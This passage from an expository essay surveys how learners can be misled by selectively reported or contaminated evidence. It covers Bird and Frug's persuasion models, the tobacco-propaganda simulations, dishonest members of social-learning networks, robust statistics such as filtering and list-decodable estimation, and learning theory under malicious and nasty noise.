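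But the bureaucrat sees twice as much evidence as the politician. Suppose that the accuracy is 3/5 and the bureaucrat first shows one signal from each pair at random. The politician learns from the signals shown, while the bureaucrat keeps the others hidden. To make later reports uninformative, the bureaucrat has to show the misleading signal from about 70.8 percent of mixed pairs, and can try to do so by showing whichever signal contradicts the majority of the hidden ones. With five hidden signals, the majority is right only 68.3 percent of the time, and a sixth doesn't help because it can produce a tie. With seven, the majority is right 71.0 percent of the time, which is just enough.

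The bureaucrat can therefore stop the politician from learning anything after the seventh period, whatever the first seven reports were. The politician's probability for either reform is then fixed at one of eight values between 0.055 and 0.945. A politician who requires 95 percent confidence will never act, and has a 29 percent chance of ending up favoring the wrong reform. Bird and Frug note that a more complicated strategy also works against a politician who acts only above 92.5 percent confidence.

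This method helps the bureaucrat less when the accuracy is just below the boundary of 1/√2 (about 0.707). At an accuracy of 0.7, the bureaucrat needs 23 periods of random disclosure before it can block further learning, and by then the politician leans toward the truth about 98 percent of the time. At the boundary itself, the bureaucrat would have to be certain of the truth before it could block learning, which never happens in finite time.

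### How far the sender can push beliefs

A sender may not want to keep the learner ignorant. In another of Bird and Frug's examples, a company that knows whether it is good wants a rating agency to accept it in as many periods as possible. The agency accepts whenever its belief that the company is good reaches a threshold. If the ranges don't overlap, the company's best policy is to show a favourable signal whenever it can, and the agency eventually learns the truth.

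If they do overlap, the company can do much better. Suppose the accuracy is 3/5, the agency accepts at a belief of 0.5, and the initial belief is 0.3. With the same numbers in the prosecutor and judge example, a sender who could design any investigation won 60 percent of the time. Bird and Frug prove that the long-run acceptance rate can come arbitrarily close to 60 percent in equilibrium, even though the company can't design its evidence or commit to a policy.

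A simple strategy partly works. The company shows favourable signals whenever possible until the agency accepts it, then makes its reports uninformative so that the agency never changes its mind. But the agency's belief usually jumps past 0.5. Since beliefs must average to the prior, any excess confidence in accepted companies means fewer companies get accepted.

The agency's belief can land exactly on the threshold only if a good company sometimes shows the unfavourable signal from a mixed pair, which lowers that belief. Bird and Frug make the company willing to do so by attaching a delay to the favourable signal. After showing the favourable signal at one of these points, the company sends uninformative reports for a while, and the agency keeps rejecting the company during that time. The delay is just long enough to make a good company indifferent between the two signals.

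This requires good and bad companies to follow a coordinated plan that the agency understands, and sometimes a public lottery to set the length of the delay, so the 60 percent is more convincing as a limit than as a prediction. The construction also fails if one favourable report would be enough to make the agency accept at the start, which in this example means an initial belief between about 0.43 and 0.5.

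### The general boundary

Bird and Frug extend the result to any finite number of states of the world, samples and possible reports. For each state, they take all the distributions of reports the sender could produce by following the rules. If no two states share a distribution, the learner's belief converges to the truth whatever the sender does, even if the sender knows the truth and adapts to everything that has happened so far. They call this the manipulation-proof law of large numbers.

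The proof uses the fact that if a sender could produce either of two distributions of reports in a given state, it could also produce their average in that state. So even if the sender changes policy every day, the long-run frequencies of its reports will be in or near the set of distributions it could produce in the true state. If the sets for different states don't overlap, there is a gap between them, and enough reports will show which set the frequencies belong to.

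If several states share more than one distribution, the learner will find out whether the true state is in that group. Within the group, a sender who knows the truth can produce any finite, Bayes-plausible set of final beliefs.

The company example shows how the method works. With an accuracy of 3/5, both kinds of company can make favourable reports 40 or 60 percent of the time. Suppose every good company chooses 60 percent and keeps to it, while a bad company chooses 60 percent with probability 3/7 and 40 percent otherwise. An agency that eventually recognises the 60 percent pattern will believe that the company is good with probability 0.5, and one that recognises the 40 percent pattern will know that it is bad. The long-run frequency plays the same role as the result of the prosecutor's investigation.

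This theorem establishes what a sender could do but not whether it would want to. A bad company that cared only about acceptance would always choose 60 percent, and the agency would then stop accepting 60 percent. The equilibrium with delays deals with this problem, but only for that example.

With more than two states, a sender may be able to hide some differences and not others. For example, a company's quality might be low, medium or high, with favourable signals 20, 50 or 80 percent of the time. The sender reports one signal from each pair. If quality is medium, the sender can make the long-run share of favourable reports anything from 25 to 75 percent. This range overlaps the ranges for low and high quality, which don't overlap each other. A medium-quality company can choose at random whether to resemble a low-quality or a high-quality one. If the learner starts out 90 percent sure that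 quality is medium and thinks low and high equally likely, it can rule out either low or high but will remain 90 percent sure of medium, however many reports it sees.

The learner should also track the full distribution of reports. In another example, an analyst draws three values from −2, 0 and 2, removes one as unrepresentative, and reports the average of the other two. Positive values are more common in one state and negative values in the other. If this difference between the states is a certain size, the analyst can make the reports average zero in both by always removing the highest value in one and the lowest in the other. A learner who tracks only the long-run average then learns nothing, but the individual reports still occur with different frequencies in the two states, so a learner who counts them will find the truth. If the difference is smaller, the analyst can make even those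 frequencies match by removing values at random with the right probabilities.

The framework also covers some false reports. Suppose a sender sees one signal each period and must report it, except in a random fraction ε of periods, when it can report anything. The frequency of favourable reports lies between (1 − ε)θ and (1 − ε)θ + ε. At an accuracy of 3/5, the ranges for good and bad companies don't overlap as long as ε is below 1/6. The learner can therefore find the truth even when the sender can fake one report in ten, but may not when the sender never lies but chooses which of two true signals to report.

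### An audience that takes studies at face value

The learner in Bird and Frug's model is a perfect Bayesian who understands the sender's strategy. Much simpler manipulation can work on learners who treat selected evidence as a random sample. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) simulates a strategy that the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway documented in the American tobacco industry. In 1954, the industry's research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised favourable studies, including independent ones, and questioned the rest.

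In the simulations, an old treatment works half the time and a new one works slightly more often, but the scientists don't know whether the new one is slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, the scientists who favour the new treatment test it on patients, and all the scientists update their beliefs on their own results and those of their neighbours in a network. Policymakers do no research and start out sceptical, with their probabilities that the new treatment is better spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. Each policymaker hears from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who sees every study but passes on only those in which the new treatment worked less than half the time.

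Weatherall and colleagues ran each version 1,000 times and looked at the runs in which the scientists reached the right conclusion. Under many conditions, the policymakers became nearly certain of the wrong one, although nobody had faked or suppressed a study.

An example with 20 scientists shows why. Each study has ten patients, and the new treatment works 55 percent of the time. About 26 percent of studies come out against it by chance, so when all the scientists test it, the propagandist has about five studies to share in each round. In a typical round, those five divide the odds that the new treatment is better by about 24. The full results of ten scientists multiply the odds by only about 7, so a policymaker who hears from the propagandist and half the scientists moves towards the wrong answer. The policymaker would need to hear from 16 of the 20 scientists to outweigh the propagandist's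 studies.

Part of the effect arises because policymakers count the same study twice when they hear about it from both the scientist and the propagandist. Weatherall and colleagues defend this as realistic, because repetition makes evidence more persuasive. When they removed the double counting, the results were similar but the propagandist was weaker, especially against policymakers who listened to many scientists. In the setting above, a policymaker who ignored duplicates would need to hear from only nine scientists for the evidence to favor the truth on average.

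More research doesn't necessarily help. If each policymaker listens to a fixed number of scientists, adding scientists gives the propagandist more studies to choose from. A long scientific debate also helps whichever side is already winning over the policymakers. Larger studies are a better defence, since few of them reach the wrong conclusion by chance. With 1,000 patients in each study instead of ten, fewer than one in 1,000 would come out against the new treatment. Weatherall and colleagues therefore recommend that funders pay for a few large studies rather than many small ones.

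The propagandist can also do original research and publish only the convenient results. This works best when each study is as small as possible. With enough money for 1,000 patients, the propagandist could run 1,000 studies of one patient each and publish the 450 or so failures. A single study of all 1,000 would almost certainly support the new treatment and leave nothing to publish. When the scientific community is large and its studies are small, sharing other people's results is cheaper and often more effective than doing original research.

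Selection can slow learning even when the reporter has no motive to mislead. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who reports one study from each side in every round. Policymakers who got all their information from this journalist still moved towards the truth, because studies in favour of the new treatment were stronger on average. But their beliefs were never more accurate than with two randomly chosen studies per round, and were often much less accurate.

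These simulations can't establish how much the tobacco campaign delayed regulation, and their policymakers never suspect that anyone has selected the evidence. A policymaker who knew the propagandist's rule could learn whether the new treatment is better just by counting the unfavourable studies, even though their contents obscure the answer. The propagandist passes on all of them, and about five of the 20 scientists will produce one in each round if the treatment is better, compared with about ten if it is worse. Weatherall and colleagues mention learners who adjust for filtering, but leave them to future work.

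*Fake News in Social Networks* (Aymanns, Foerster and Georg, 2017) provides some evidence that awareness of an adversary helps. In its simulations, groups of ten users were trained to use a private signal and their neighbours' past choices to judge whether a claim was true. An adversary then biased some of the private signals. The attack was less effective when the users had trained with an adversary present. This result may not carry over to a selective reporter, because the adversary biased signals rather than choosing which true ones to report.

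### Dishonest members of a network

People also learn by exchanging opinions, and some may lie about what they have seen. *Deception in Social Learning* (Ntemos, Bordignon and colleagues, 2021) studies a network whose members receive private signals about which of two hypotheses is true. Each member repeatedly updates on its own signals and averages its beliefs with its neighbours'. Dishonest members do the same but deliberately misinterpret their signals. They don't know which hypothesis is true, and nobody checks for dishonesty.

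The whole network ends up believing the wrong hypothesis if

Σ influence × informativeness, over honest members < Σ influence × distortion, over dishonest members

Influence is a member's long-run weight in the network's shared opinion, which depends on who listens to whom. Informativeness is how strongly an honest member's signals favour the truth on average, measured by the log-likelihood ratio. Distortion measures, on the same scale, how strongly a dishonest member's interpretation favours the falsehood. If the inequality is reversed, everyone converges to the truth.

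Such a network therefore has no fixed share of dishonest members that it can tolerate. A few well-connected liars can do more harm than many at the edges. An earlier paper by the same group, *Social Learning under Inferential Attacks* (2020), proved that even a single liar can mislead everybody, whichever hypothesis is true, if the liar's own signals carry some information and it knows how informative the honest members are as a group.

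A lone liar may have to claim absurdly strong evidence to do this. In a group of 99 honest members and one dishonest one, all with equal influence and signals of accuracy 3/5, an honest member treats each signal as evidence of 1.5 to 1. The dishonest member would have to reverse the meaning of its own signals and treat each one as evidence of more than 1.5⁹⁹ to 1, or over 10¹⁷ to 1. If nobody could claim more than 1.5 to 1 for a signal, dishonest members who didn't know the truth would need more than half the total influence.

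The honest members can protect themselves by ignoring extreme opinions. In *Defending Non-Bayesian Learning against Adversarial Attacks*, Su and Vaidya (2016) allow up to f dishonest members, who may know everything about the network, work together and tell different lies to different neighbours. Honest members know the limit f but not who is dishonest. For each pair of hypotheses, an honest member collects its neighbours' log likelihood ratios, discards the f highest and the f lowest, and averages the rest with its own previous value. It then adds the evidence from all the private signals it has received so far.

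Su and Vaidya prove that every honest member will learn the truth if the network is well enough connected and the honest members have enough information between them. Both conditions apply to the network that remains after removing the dishonest members and then up to f more incoming links from each honest member. Whichever links are removed, there must be exactly one group whose members can all reach one another and receive nothing from outside the group. That group's signals must also be enough to tell the hypotheses apart.

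If everyone can hear everyone else, the first condition holds when fewer than a third of the members are dishonest. A network of ten can therefore tolerate three dishonest members. The remaining group could contain as few as four of the seven honest members, so every set of four must have enough information to identify the truth. A sparser network may tolerate far fewer dishonest members. A member with only 2f neighbours would discard everything it heard and rely on its own signals.

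## When part of the data is false: robust statistics

Su and Vaidya's honest members can safely discard the most extreme opinions they hear because they know how many neighbours might be lying. Statisticians have applied similar ideas to data since the 1960s. In robust statistics, they look for estimates that stay close to the truth when an adversary controls no more than a known fraction ε of the data.

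### Adding, removing and replacing

In Huber's mixture model, the adversary adds false points but cannot control which honest points the learner sees. The textbook chapter *Introduction to Robust Statistics* describes two other kinds of contamination. In subtractive contamination, the adversary removes a fraction ε of the honest data. This is the statistical version of selected evidence, since everything the learner sees is true. In general contamination, the adversary replaces a fraction ε of the honest data with false points. The strongest version lets the adversary inspect the whole sample before making changes.

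Replacing points does more damage than adding them because the adversary chooses which honest points to discard. *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (2025) explains that when an adversary only adds points, the false points take the place of randomly selected honest ones.

Suppose that honest data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that ε is 0.1, and that the sample is large enough to ignore chance. An adversary who adds points can place them as far out as it likes, so it can move the mean without limit. It can raise the median only to about 0.14, the value with 0.5 / 0.9, or 55.6 percent, of the honest data below it. An adversary who removes the top tenth of the data lowers the mean by about 0.195 and the median by 0.126. One who moves the lowest tenth far to the right raises the median by 0.253 and can raise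 the mean without limit.

Removing points does limited damage to the mean here because the adversary can delete only points already in the data. Deleting a few of them would shift the mean a long way only if the honest data contained extreme values.

The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest contamination fraction that can make its error arbitrarily large. It is 0 for the mean and 1/2 for the median when the adversary can add or replace points. But the median estimates the mean well only for symmetric data. For skewed data, statisticians often use a trimmed mean, which drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. The learner must choose that share in advance, which requires some idea of ε.

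### Why some error always remains

Collecting more data reduces the error due to chance but not the error due to the adversary. Suppose the honest data could come from either of two similar distributions. If the adversary can make both look like the same third distribution, the learner cannot determine which one is real, however much data it collects.

An adversary can make the two distributions look identical if their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event, is small enough. An adversary who adds points can raise both density curves to the higher of the two everywhere. One who removes points can lower both to the lower of the two, and one who replaces points can turn both into their average. *Introduction to Robust Statistics* shows that these constructions work when the distance is at most ε / (1 − ε) for adding, ε for removing and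 2ε for replacing.

For two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means θ apart, the distance is

2Φ(θ/2) − 1, or about 0.4θ when θ is small,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal value falls below x. When ε is 0.1, an adversary who adds points can hide a distance of 0.111, which corresponds to a θ of 0.279. A learner who can't tell a mean of 0 from a mean of 0.279 does best in the worst case by guessing the midpoint, and is then wrong by 0.14 either way. That is exactly the furthest this adversary can move the median. The same calculation gives 0.126 for removing and 0.253 for replacing, which also match, so no estimator has a better worst case than the median in this example. For small ε, the unavoidable error is about 1.25ε when the adversary adds or removes points and 2.5ε when it replaces them.

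The error can be much larger if the learner knows less about the honest data, such as only that its standard deviation is at most 1. Suppose nine insurance policies in ten cost the insurer nothing and the tenth costs 3.33, so the mean is 0.33 and the standard deviation is 1. If an adversary removes the costly tenth, the learner cannot distinguish these policies from ones that never cost anything. In general, a value of about 1/√ε that occurs with probability ε adds about √ε to the mean. An adversary can hide such rare, large values by removing them, so the unavoidable error is of order √ε instead of ε.

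For the LessWrong coin, the distance between the two possible biases is 1/3, so an adversary who knows the bias can make the two biases look identical by removing a third of the tosses, replacing a sixth of them, or adding false ones until they make up a quarter of the total. The sender in the original post removed 95 percent of the tosses. For Bird and Frug's signals with an accuracy of 3/5, the distance is 1/5, and the formula for adding false data gives a limit of 1/6 on faked reports, the same as in their model.

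### Finding false points in many dimensions

The median is harder to generalise when each data point consists of many measurements. Suppose each point has 400 measurements, which are independent and standard normal in honest data. Honest points then lie about √400 = 20 from the centre. The adversary adds false points, a tenth of the total, in which every measurement is 1. These points don't stand out, because 1 is an ordinary value and they are also 20 from the centre. But they shift the mean by 0.1 in each measurement, which moves it a total distance of 0.1 × 20 = 2. Taking the median of each measurement separately is even worse, because each median shifts by 0.14, for a total of 2.8.

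The measurement-by-measurement median has a breakdown point of 1/2 however many measurements there are, so the breakdown point is a poor guide to the size of the error. A better estimator, the Tukey median, keeps the error of order ε in any number of dimensions, although its breakdown point can be as low as 1/3. It relies on the fact that the ordinary median works along any single line through the data. Along the line towards the false data, most honest points are within 3 of the centre and the false ones are at 20, so the median barely moves. But there are infinitely many lines, and the number needed for even a representative set grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For decades, every known method either took exponential time or had an error that grew with the dimension.

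In 2016, two groups of computer scientists found fast methods that avoid most of this error. One group's paper, *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016), introduced an algorithm called the filter. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, explain that the learner doesn't have to find every false point, because false points scattered in random directions largely cancel out. Many false points must pull in roughly the same direction to move the mean far, which increases the variance in that direction.

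Suppose a fraction ε of false points moves the mean by Δ. On average they must lie Δ/ε from the true mean in that direction, so they add at least

ε × (Δ/ε)² = Δ²/ε

to the variance around the true mean. With ε at 0.1, a shift of 2 adds at least 40, when the honest variance is only 1. A shift of 0.1 adds only 0.1, which is harder to notice but also does less harm.

After discarding any points that are absurdly far from the rest, one version of the filter works as follows:

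1. Compute the mean of the remaining points and find the direction in which they vary most. This direction is the leading eigenvector of their covariance matrix, which a computer can find quickly.
2. If the variance in that direction is close to what honest data would produce, stop and report the mean.
3. Otherwise, give each point a score equal to its squared distance from the mean along that direction, and set the score to zero for all but the highest-scoring fraction ε.
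4. Remove each point with a probability proportional to its score, so that the highest-scoring point always goes. Then return to step 1.

In the example with 400 measurements, the variance in the direction of the false points is about 37 instead of 1. These points have by far the highest scores, so the filter soon removes most of them.

In less obvious cases, the filter removes honest points too. But when the variance is clearly too high, false points account for at least half of the total score, so on average each round removes at least as many false points as honest ones. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that, with probability at least two thirds, at most a fraction 6ε of the honest points are ever missing, including those the adversary took out. The learner can also reduce the weight of points instead of removing them, which avoids relying on chance but tends to be slower.

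An adversary who replaces points can partly hide from the filter by deleting the most extreme honest points. This lowers the variance, which offsets the variance that the false points add. For normal data, the most extreme fraction ε of points contributes variance of order ε log(1/ε). Setting Δ²/ε equal to this variance gives a hidden shift of order ε√log(1/ε), which is also the filter's error. The error doesn't depend on the number of dimensions d, although the sample must grow in proportion to d/ε². If the learner knows only that the variance in every direction is at most σ², the error is of order σ√ε, which matches the unavoidable error for such data.

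For normal data, the unavoidable error is of order ε, slightly smaller than the filter's error. A more elaborate filter achieves this smaller error if the adversary can only add points. If the adversary can replace points, there is evidence that no fast method can achieve it. The evidence is that any method that uses only averages over the data, as most known methods do, would need more than polynomial time.

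The proofs also require the honest data to be stable, meaning that deleting any fraction ε of the honest points would leave the mean and variance of the rest close to their true values in every direction. A large enough sample from a well-behaved distribution is almost always stable. In effect, the learner must already know that selection alone couldn't do much damage, and must know roughly how much honest data vary in order to recognise excess variance.

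According to *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017), a direct implementation of the original filter was so conservative that in many realistic cases it removed no false points. An improved version was tested on genetic data from Europeans. A standard analysis of these data produces a rough map of Europe. False points distort the map, and the improved filter recovered it.

### When most of the data are false

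If at least half the data are false, the adversary can supply an exact copy of the honest data shifted to a different centre, and the learner can't tell which is the original. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) study learning when only a small fraction α of the data is honest. They use list-decodable learning, in which the learner produces a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be close to the truth.

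If only a fraction α = 0.1 of the data is honest, the adversary can create nine convincing decoys, so the learner needs a list of about ten candidate means. False points that resemble the honest data do little harm, and those that differ form separate clusters. Charikar and colleagues prove that one candidate will be within about σ/√α of the true mean, up to logarithmic factors, where σ² bounds the variance of the honest data in every direction. This error bound doesn't grow with the number of dimensions.

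A longer list can bring one candidate closer to the truth. For normal data with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) shows that a list of size

exp(O(log²(1/α) / ρ²))

is enough to include a candidate within ρ of the true mean. The price is steep, since halving ρ multiplies the exponent by four.

A little trusted data can be enough to identify the right candidate. Charikar and colleagues call this the semi-verified model and estimate that choosing among m candidates takes about log m verified points. If one of ten candidates is exactly right and the other nine are at least six standard deviations away, a single trusted point will be closest to the right one almost 99 percent of the time. Without the list of candidates, that point would be nearly useless, because a point with 400 measurements is typically 20 standard deviations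 from the true mean.

The untrusted data help by narrowing an enormous range of possible answers to a short list. They don't help in the coin problem, because the list would contain both coins, and the learner already had that list.

### Data hidden for unknown reasons

An adversary who removes the top tenth of the data leaves the learner with no observations from that range. Often a sender has less control. For example, supporters of one political party may be less likely to answer a survey, but some still do. *Estimation beyond Missing (Completely) at Random* (Ma, Verchand and colleagues, 2024) studies this weaker form of selection, which it calls realisable contamination. In the simplest version, the adversary can hide any observation with a probability that depends on its value but never exceeds ε, so every observation has at least a 1 − ε chance of reaching the learner. The learner knows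 how many observations are hidden, and those it sees are true.

This restriction removes the permanent error for normal data. To make two possible means look alike, the adversary has to hide observations wherever one density is higher than the other, and it can do this only where the ratio between the densities is at most 1 / (1 − ε). For normal distributions with means 0 and θ, the ratio at x is exp(θx − θ²/2), which exceeds any limit once x is large enough. If ε is 1/2, the limit is 2. The adversary then cannot fully hide a difference of 0.5 between the means above about x = 1.6, and one observation in 20 is higher than that. It can hide a difference of 0.1 up to about x = 7, and fewer than one observation in 100 billion is higher than that.

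The learner can therefore get as close to the truth as it likes, even if the adversary can hide most of the data, but progress is extremely slow. When σ is 1, reaching an error of ρ takes a sample of order

exp((c/ρ)²), where c is proportional to log(1 / (1 − ε)),

in addition to the usual number of observations. If the learner knows only that the variance is finite, some error remains forever, but it is smaller than for an adversary who can also invent data. With ε at 0.1, Ma and colleagues' rates are about 0.11 and 0.33 standard deviations, ignoring constant factors.

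Coin tosses have no extreme values, so the learner can't detect the adversary by looking for outliers. In the LessWrong example, heads is twice as likely with one coin as with the other, and tails is half as likely. The learner will eventually identify the coin if every toss has more than a 1/2 chance of reaching it. If the adversary can hide tosses with a probability of 1/2 or more, it can make the two coins look the same no matter how many tosses the learner sees.

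Fast methods need even more data when there are many dimensions. Verchand, Pensia and colleagues (2026) show in *High-dimensional estimation with missing data* that, for a fixed ε, roughly d × exp(1/ρ²) observations are enough to reach an error of ρ in d dimensions if computing time is unlimited, but that the usual families of fast algorithms need roughly d^(1/ρ²). Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.5 in 100 dimensions would take about 5,500 observations with unlimited computing time and 100 million with those fast algorithms. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas (2026) independently find a similar gap in *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination*. The gap largely disappears in linear regression, where Verchand and colleagues give a fast method that needs little more data than the theoretical minimum.

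Limiting what the adversary can alter also helps when it can lie. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (2026) considers a learner who predicts an outcome from several known facts. If the adversary can falsify only the outcomes, the learner's error shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, again very slowly. If it can falsify the facts as well, the error stops shrinking at a level proportional to ε.

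These results require the learner to know the shape of the honest distribution far into its tails. They also don't apply to a sender who can suppress one kind of evidence completely, like the propagandist who never passes on a favourable study.

### From estimates to beliefs

Much of this work is about estimating a number, but some is about choosing between two hypotheses, which is closer to updating beliefs. In 1965, Huber found the best test for a learner who knows ε. As *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* explains, the learner finds the contaminated versions of the two hypotheses that are hardest to tell apart, then uses the ordinary likelihood ratio between them.

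In the coin problem, suppose that up to a tenth of the tosses the learner sees may be fake. To confuse the learner most, the adversary adds fake tails if the coin favours heads and fake heads if it favours tails. The share of heads is then 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6 if the coin favours heads and 0.9 × 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.4 if it favours tails. Each head should therefore count as evidence of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 to 1 that the coin favours heads, instead of 2 to 1. If 100 tosses include 70 heads, the combined evidence is about 11 million to 1 instead of about a trillion to 1.

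When observations can take many values, this method caps how much each one counts. Suppose the data come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of either 0 or 1. Taken at face value, an observation of 3 favours the higher mean by 12 to 1. If a tenth of the data may be fake, no single observation should count for more than about 1.9 to 1.

The table gives the corresponding figures for all three adversaries.

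| Adversary | Largest shift in the normal mean, ε = 0.1 | Largest shift in the normal median, ε = 0.1 | Evidence from one head, ε = 0.1 | Value of ε at which the two coins look identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds points | No limit | 0.140 | 1.5 to 1 | 1/4 |
| Removes points | 0.195 | 0.126 | 1.7 to 1 | 1/3 |
| Replaces points | No limit | 0.253 | 1.3 to 1 | 1/6 |

A learner can use these reduced ratios in Bayes' rule. The resulting posterior is correct only if the adversary is the most damaging one. Even if it is not, the combined ratio in favour of a false hypothesis has at most a 1/t chance of reaching t to 1, provided the adversary has to act without seeing the sample. For the test itself, letting the adversary see the sample first has about the same effect as a slightly larger ε.

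More than 60 years ago, Huber worked out the most confusing distributions for an adversary who adds or replaces data. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* was the first to do so for an adversary who removes data, in 2026. It also shows that hiding evidence is almost as powerful as falsifying it in this setting. If one adversary can remove slightly more than twice as much data as another can replace, the first makes the learner's task at least as hard as the second does, up to a constant factor in the sample size.

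All of this requires a reliable limit on ε. For some pairs of hypotheses, underestimating ε by a tiny proportion produces a test whose two error rates add up to nearly 1, which is about as bad as guessing. Overestimating it by a tiny proportion can greatly increase the amount of data required. These are specially constructed cases with three possible outcomes. The coin problem doesn't need such a precise limit, because a test based on whether more than half the tosses are heads works for any share of fake tosses below a quarter.

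The median doesn't require the learner to know ε either, but a learner who doesn't know ε can't say how far off the median might be. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (2024) considers a learner who knows only that ε is at most 0.05. Even if the data turn out to be clean, the width of a valid confidence interval shrinks in proportion to 1/√log n, where n is the sample size, instead of the usual 1/√n. For large n, halving the width means raising the sample size to about the fourth power, rather than multiplying it by four. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) explains that this happens because contaminated data with one mean can look just like clean data with another.

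The learner also needs many comparable observations, and the adversary must leave most of them alone. A tenant who sees one letter out of ten meets neither condition. Former tenants recommend good flats 80 percent of the time and bad ones 40 percent. Even with a large pile of letters, a landlord who can hide 40 percent of them can make the two kinds of flat look the same, and this landlord has hidden 90 percent. A tenant using robust statistics would ignore the letter, but under the unraveling argument it is strong evidence against the flat if the tenant knows that there are ten.

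## Learning a rule from manipulated examples

Robust statistics helps a learner estimate a number or choose between two hypotheses, but a bank that learns from past loans wants a rule for predicting whether each new applicant will repay. In learning theory, the learner starts with a class of candidate rules and a set of labelled examples, here past borrowers marked as having repaid or defaulted. The simplest version of the problem assumes that one of the candidate rules is always right. The learner wants a low error rate on new cases from the honest population.

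A more flexible class of rules takes more examples to learn. The standard measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the candidate rules can label in every possible way. Suppose each candidate rule is a cut-off on a credit score and predicts that everyone above it will repay. Some cut-offs predict that a given borrower will repay, and others predict that the borrower will default. But no cut-off predicts that the lower-scoring of two borrowers will repay and the other will default, so the VC dimension is 1. If each rule instead predicts repayment for everyone within some range of scores, the VC dimension is 2, because a range that includes the lowest and highest of three scores must include the middle one.

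If the set of candidate rules has VC dimension d, the best methods have an expected error of order d/n after n random examples. A learner that picks any candidate rule that fits all the examples has an error of order d log(n/d)/n at worst, which is slightly larger.

### When some examples are false

In 1985, Leslie Valiant introduced a model in which an adversary supplies some of the examples. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, worked out how much of this a learner can tolerate. Each example is honest with probability 1 − η. Otherwise, the adversary can supply any case with any label, knowing the true rule, the population and the learner's calculations so far. (Learning theorists usually write η for the adversary's share and ε for the error that the learner is willing to accept, and this section does the same.)

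Kearns and Li prove that for almost any class of rules, no learner can guarantee an error below ε once η reaches ε / (1 + ε). For example, suppose two candidate rules disagree only about self-employed applicants, who make up 10 percent of the population. The first predicts that they all repay, and the second that they all default. Of the bank's 1,100 examples, 1,000 are honest. If the first rule is right, about 100 of the honest examples are self-employed people who repaid, and the adversary invents 100 who defaulted. If the second rule is right, the adversary invents 100 who repaid. The bank sees the same data in both cases, so whichever rule it picks could be wrong about every self-employed applicant, an error of 10 percent.

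The adversary needs as many false examples of the disputed kind as there are honest ones, so

η = (1 − η) × ε, which gives η = ε / (1 + ε)

When ε is 0.1, η is 1/11, or 100 examples in 1,100. An adversary with a larger share can act honestly some of the time. Kearns and Li's own proof uses two disputed kinds of case, because their learner asks for positive and negative examples separately. They also show that if η is less than ε/4 and the sample is large enough, the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples has an error below ε. However, finding that rule can take impractically long.

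A learner who sees only positive examples is much more vulnerable. Kearns and Li show that such a learner can succeed with high probability only if η is below ε / (d − 1), where d is the VC dimension. If ε is 0.1 and d is 21, η must be below 0.5%. The true rule may reject one kind of case and accept many others that are individually rare. The adversary only has to present the rejected kind as a positive example as often as one of the rare kinds occurs, because the learner has no negative examples that would expose the fake.

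The bank in the example could halve its worst-case error by tossing a coin for each self-employed applicant. Blanc (2026) proves in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* that, in general, randomised rules halve the lowest error a learner can guarantee, from η / (1 − η) to η / (2(1 − η)).

In Valiant's model, chance decides which examples the adversary controls. In the harsher "nasty" model, the adversary reads the whole sample before picking which examples to replace. If the bank has 1,000 honest examples, the adversary can replace 50 of the 100 self-employed people who repaid with 50 who defaulted. This confuses the bank as much as before, but the adversary has tampered with only 5 percent of the data instead of 9. In general, the best guaranteed error for a rule that doesn't use chance rises to 2η. Blanc shows that a randomised rule can reduce it to 1.5η when the learner doesn't know the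 population.

The difference between the models can be much larger when computing time is limited and the population is fixed in advance. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) find in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* that, given a standard assumption from cryptography, fast methods for some classes can then tolerate a malicious share 10 or 1,000 times as large as the nasty share. If the learner must instead cope with every possible population, any class that a fast method can learn with malicious errors can also be learned by a fast method with nasty ones, with roughly η in extra error.

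Part of the explanation is that malicious errors can leave clues. If the same case appears once with each label, the adversary must have supplied at least one of them. A nasty adversary can avoid the contradiction by replacing the honest copy. For methods that ignore contradictory pairs, the two models differ by at most about a factor of two.

### Adding only correct examples

Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty study a "monotone" adversary, which sees n random examples and then adds any number of correctly labelled ones. This setting is closer to the problem of selected evidence.

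Larsen and colleagues give a short proof that a learner who picks any rule that fits all the data is safe from serious harm. A rule that fits the combined data must also fit the n random examples within it. With high probability, every candidate rule that fits those n examples has an error of order d log(n/d)/n or less, where d is the VC dimension. The learner therefore keeps this guarantee without knowing which examples are random, even if the adversary adds a million others. With d = 10 and n = 10,000, the bound is about 0.7 percent if we ignore constant factors, compared with 0.1 percent for the best methods on clean data.

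The proof relies on two assumptions that often fail for selected evidence. The first is that all the random examples are still in the data, but a landlord who shows one letter has removed the rest. The second is that the true rule fits every example perfectly. No rule predicts individual coin tosses, so someone can make a tails-leaning coin look heads-leaning by adding genuine heads from other tosses.

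The methods that do best on clean data are more vulnerable to manipulated examples. One of them, the one-inclusion graph algorithm, lists every way that the candidate rules could label the training cases and the new case together. It links two labellings if they differ on exactly one case. For each link, it chooses one of the two labellings, making sure that no labelling is rejected more than d times. If the training labels leave the new case undecided, the algorithm predicts the label that the chosen labelling gives that case.

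Suppose we treat each of the n + 1 cases in turn as the new one. The algorithm would make a mistake only where the true labelling loses, so it would make at most d mistakes. If all the cases come from the same random source, the new one is equally likely to be any of them, so the expected error is at most d / (n + 1).

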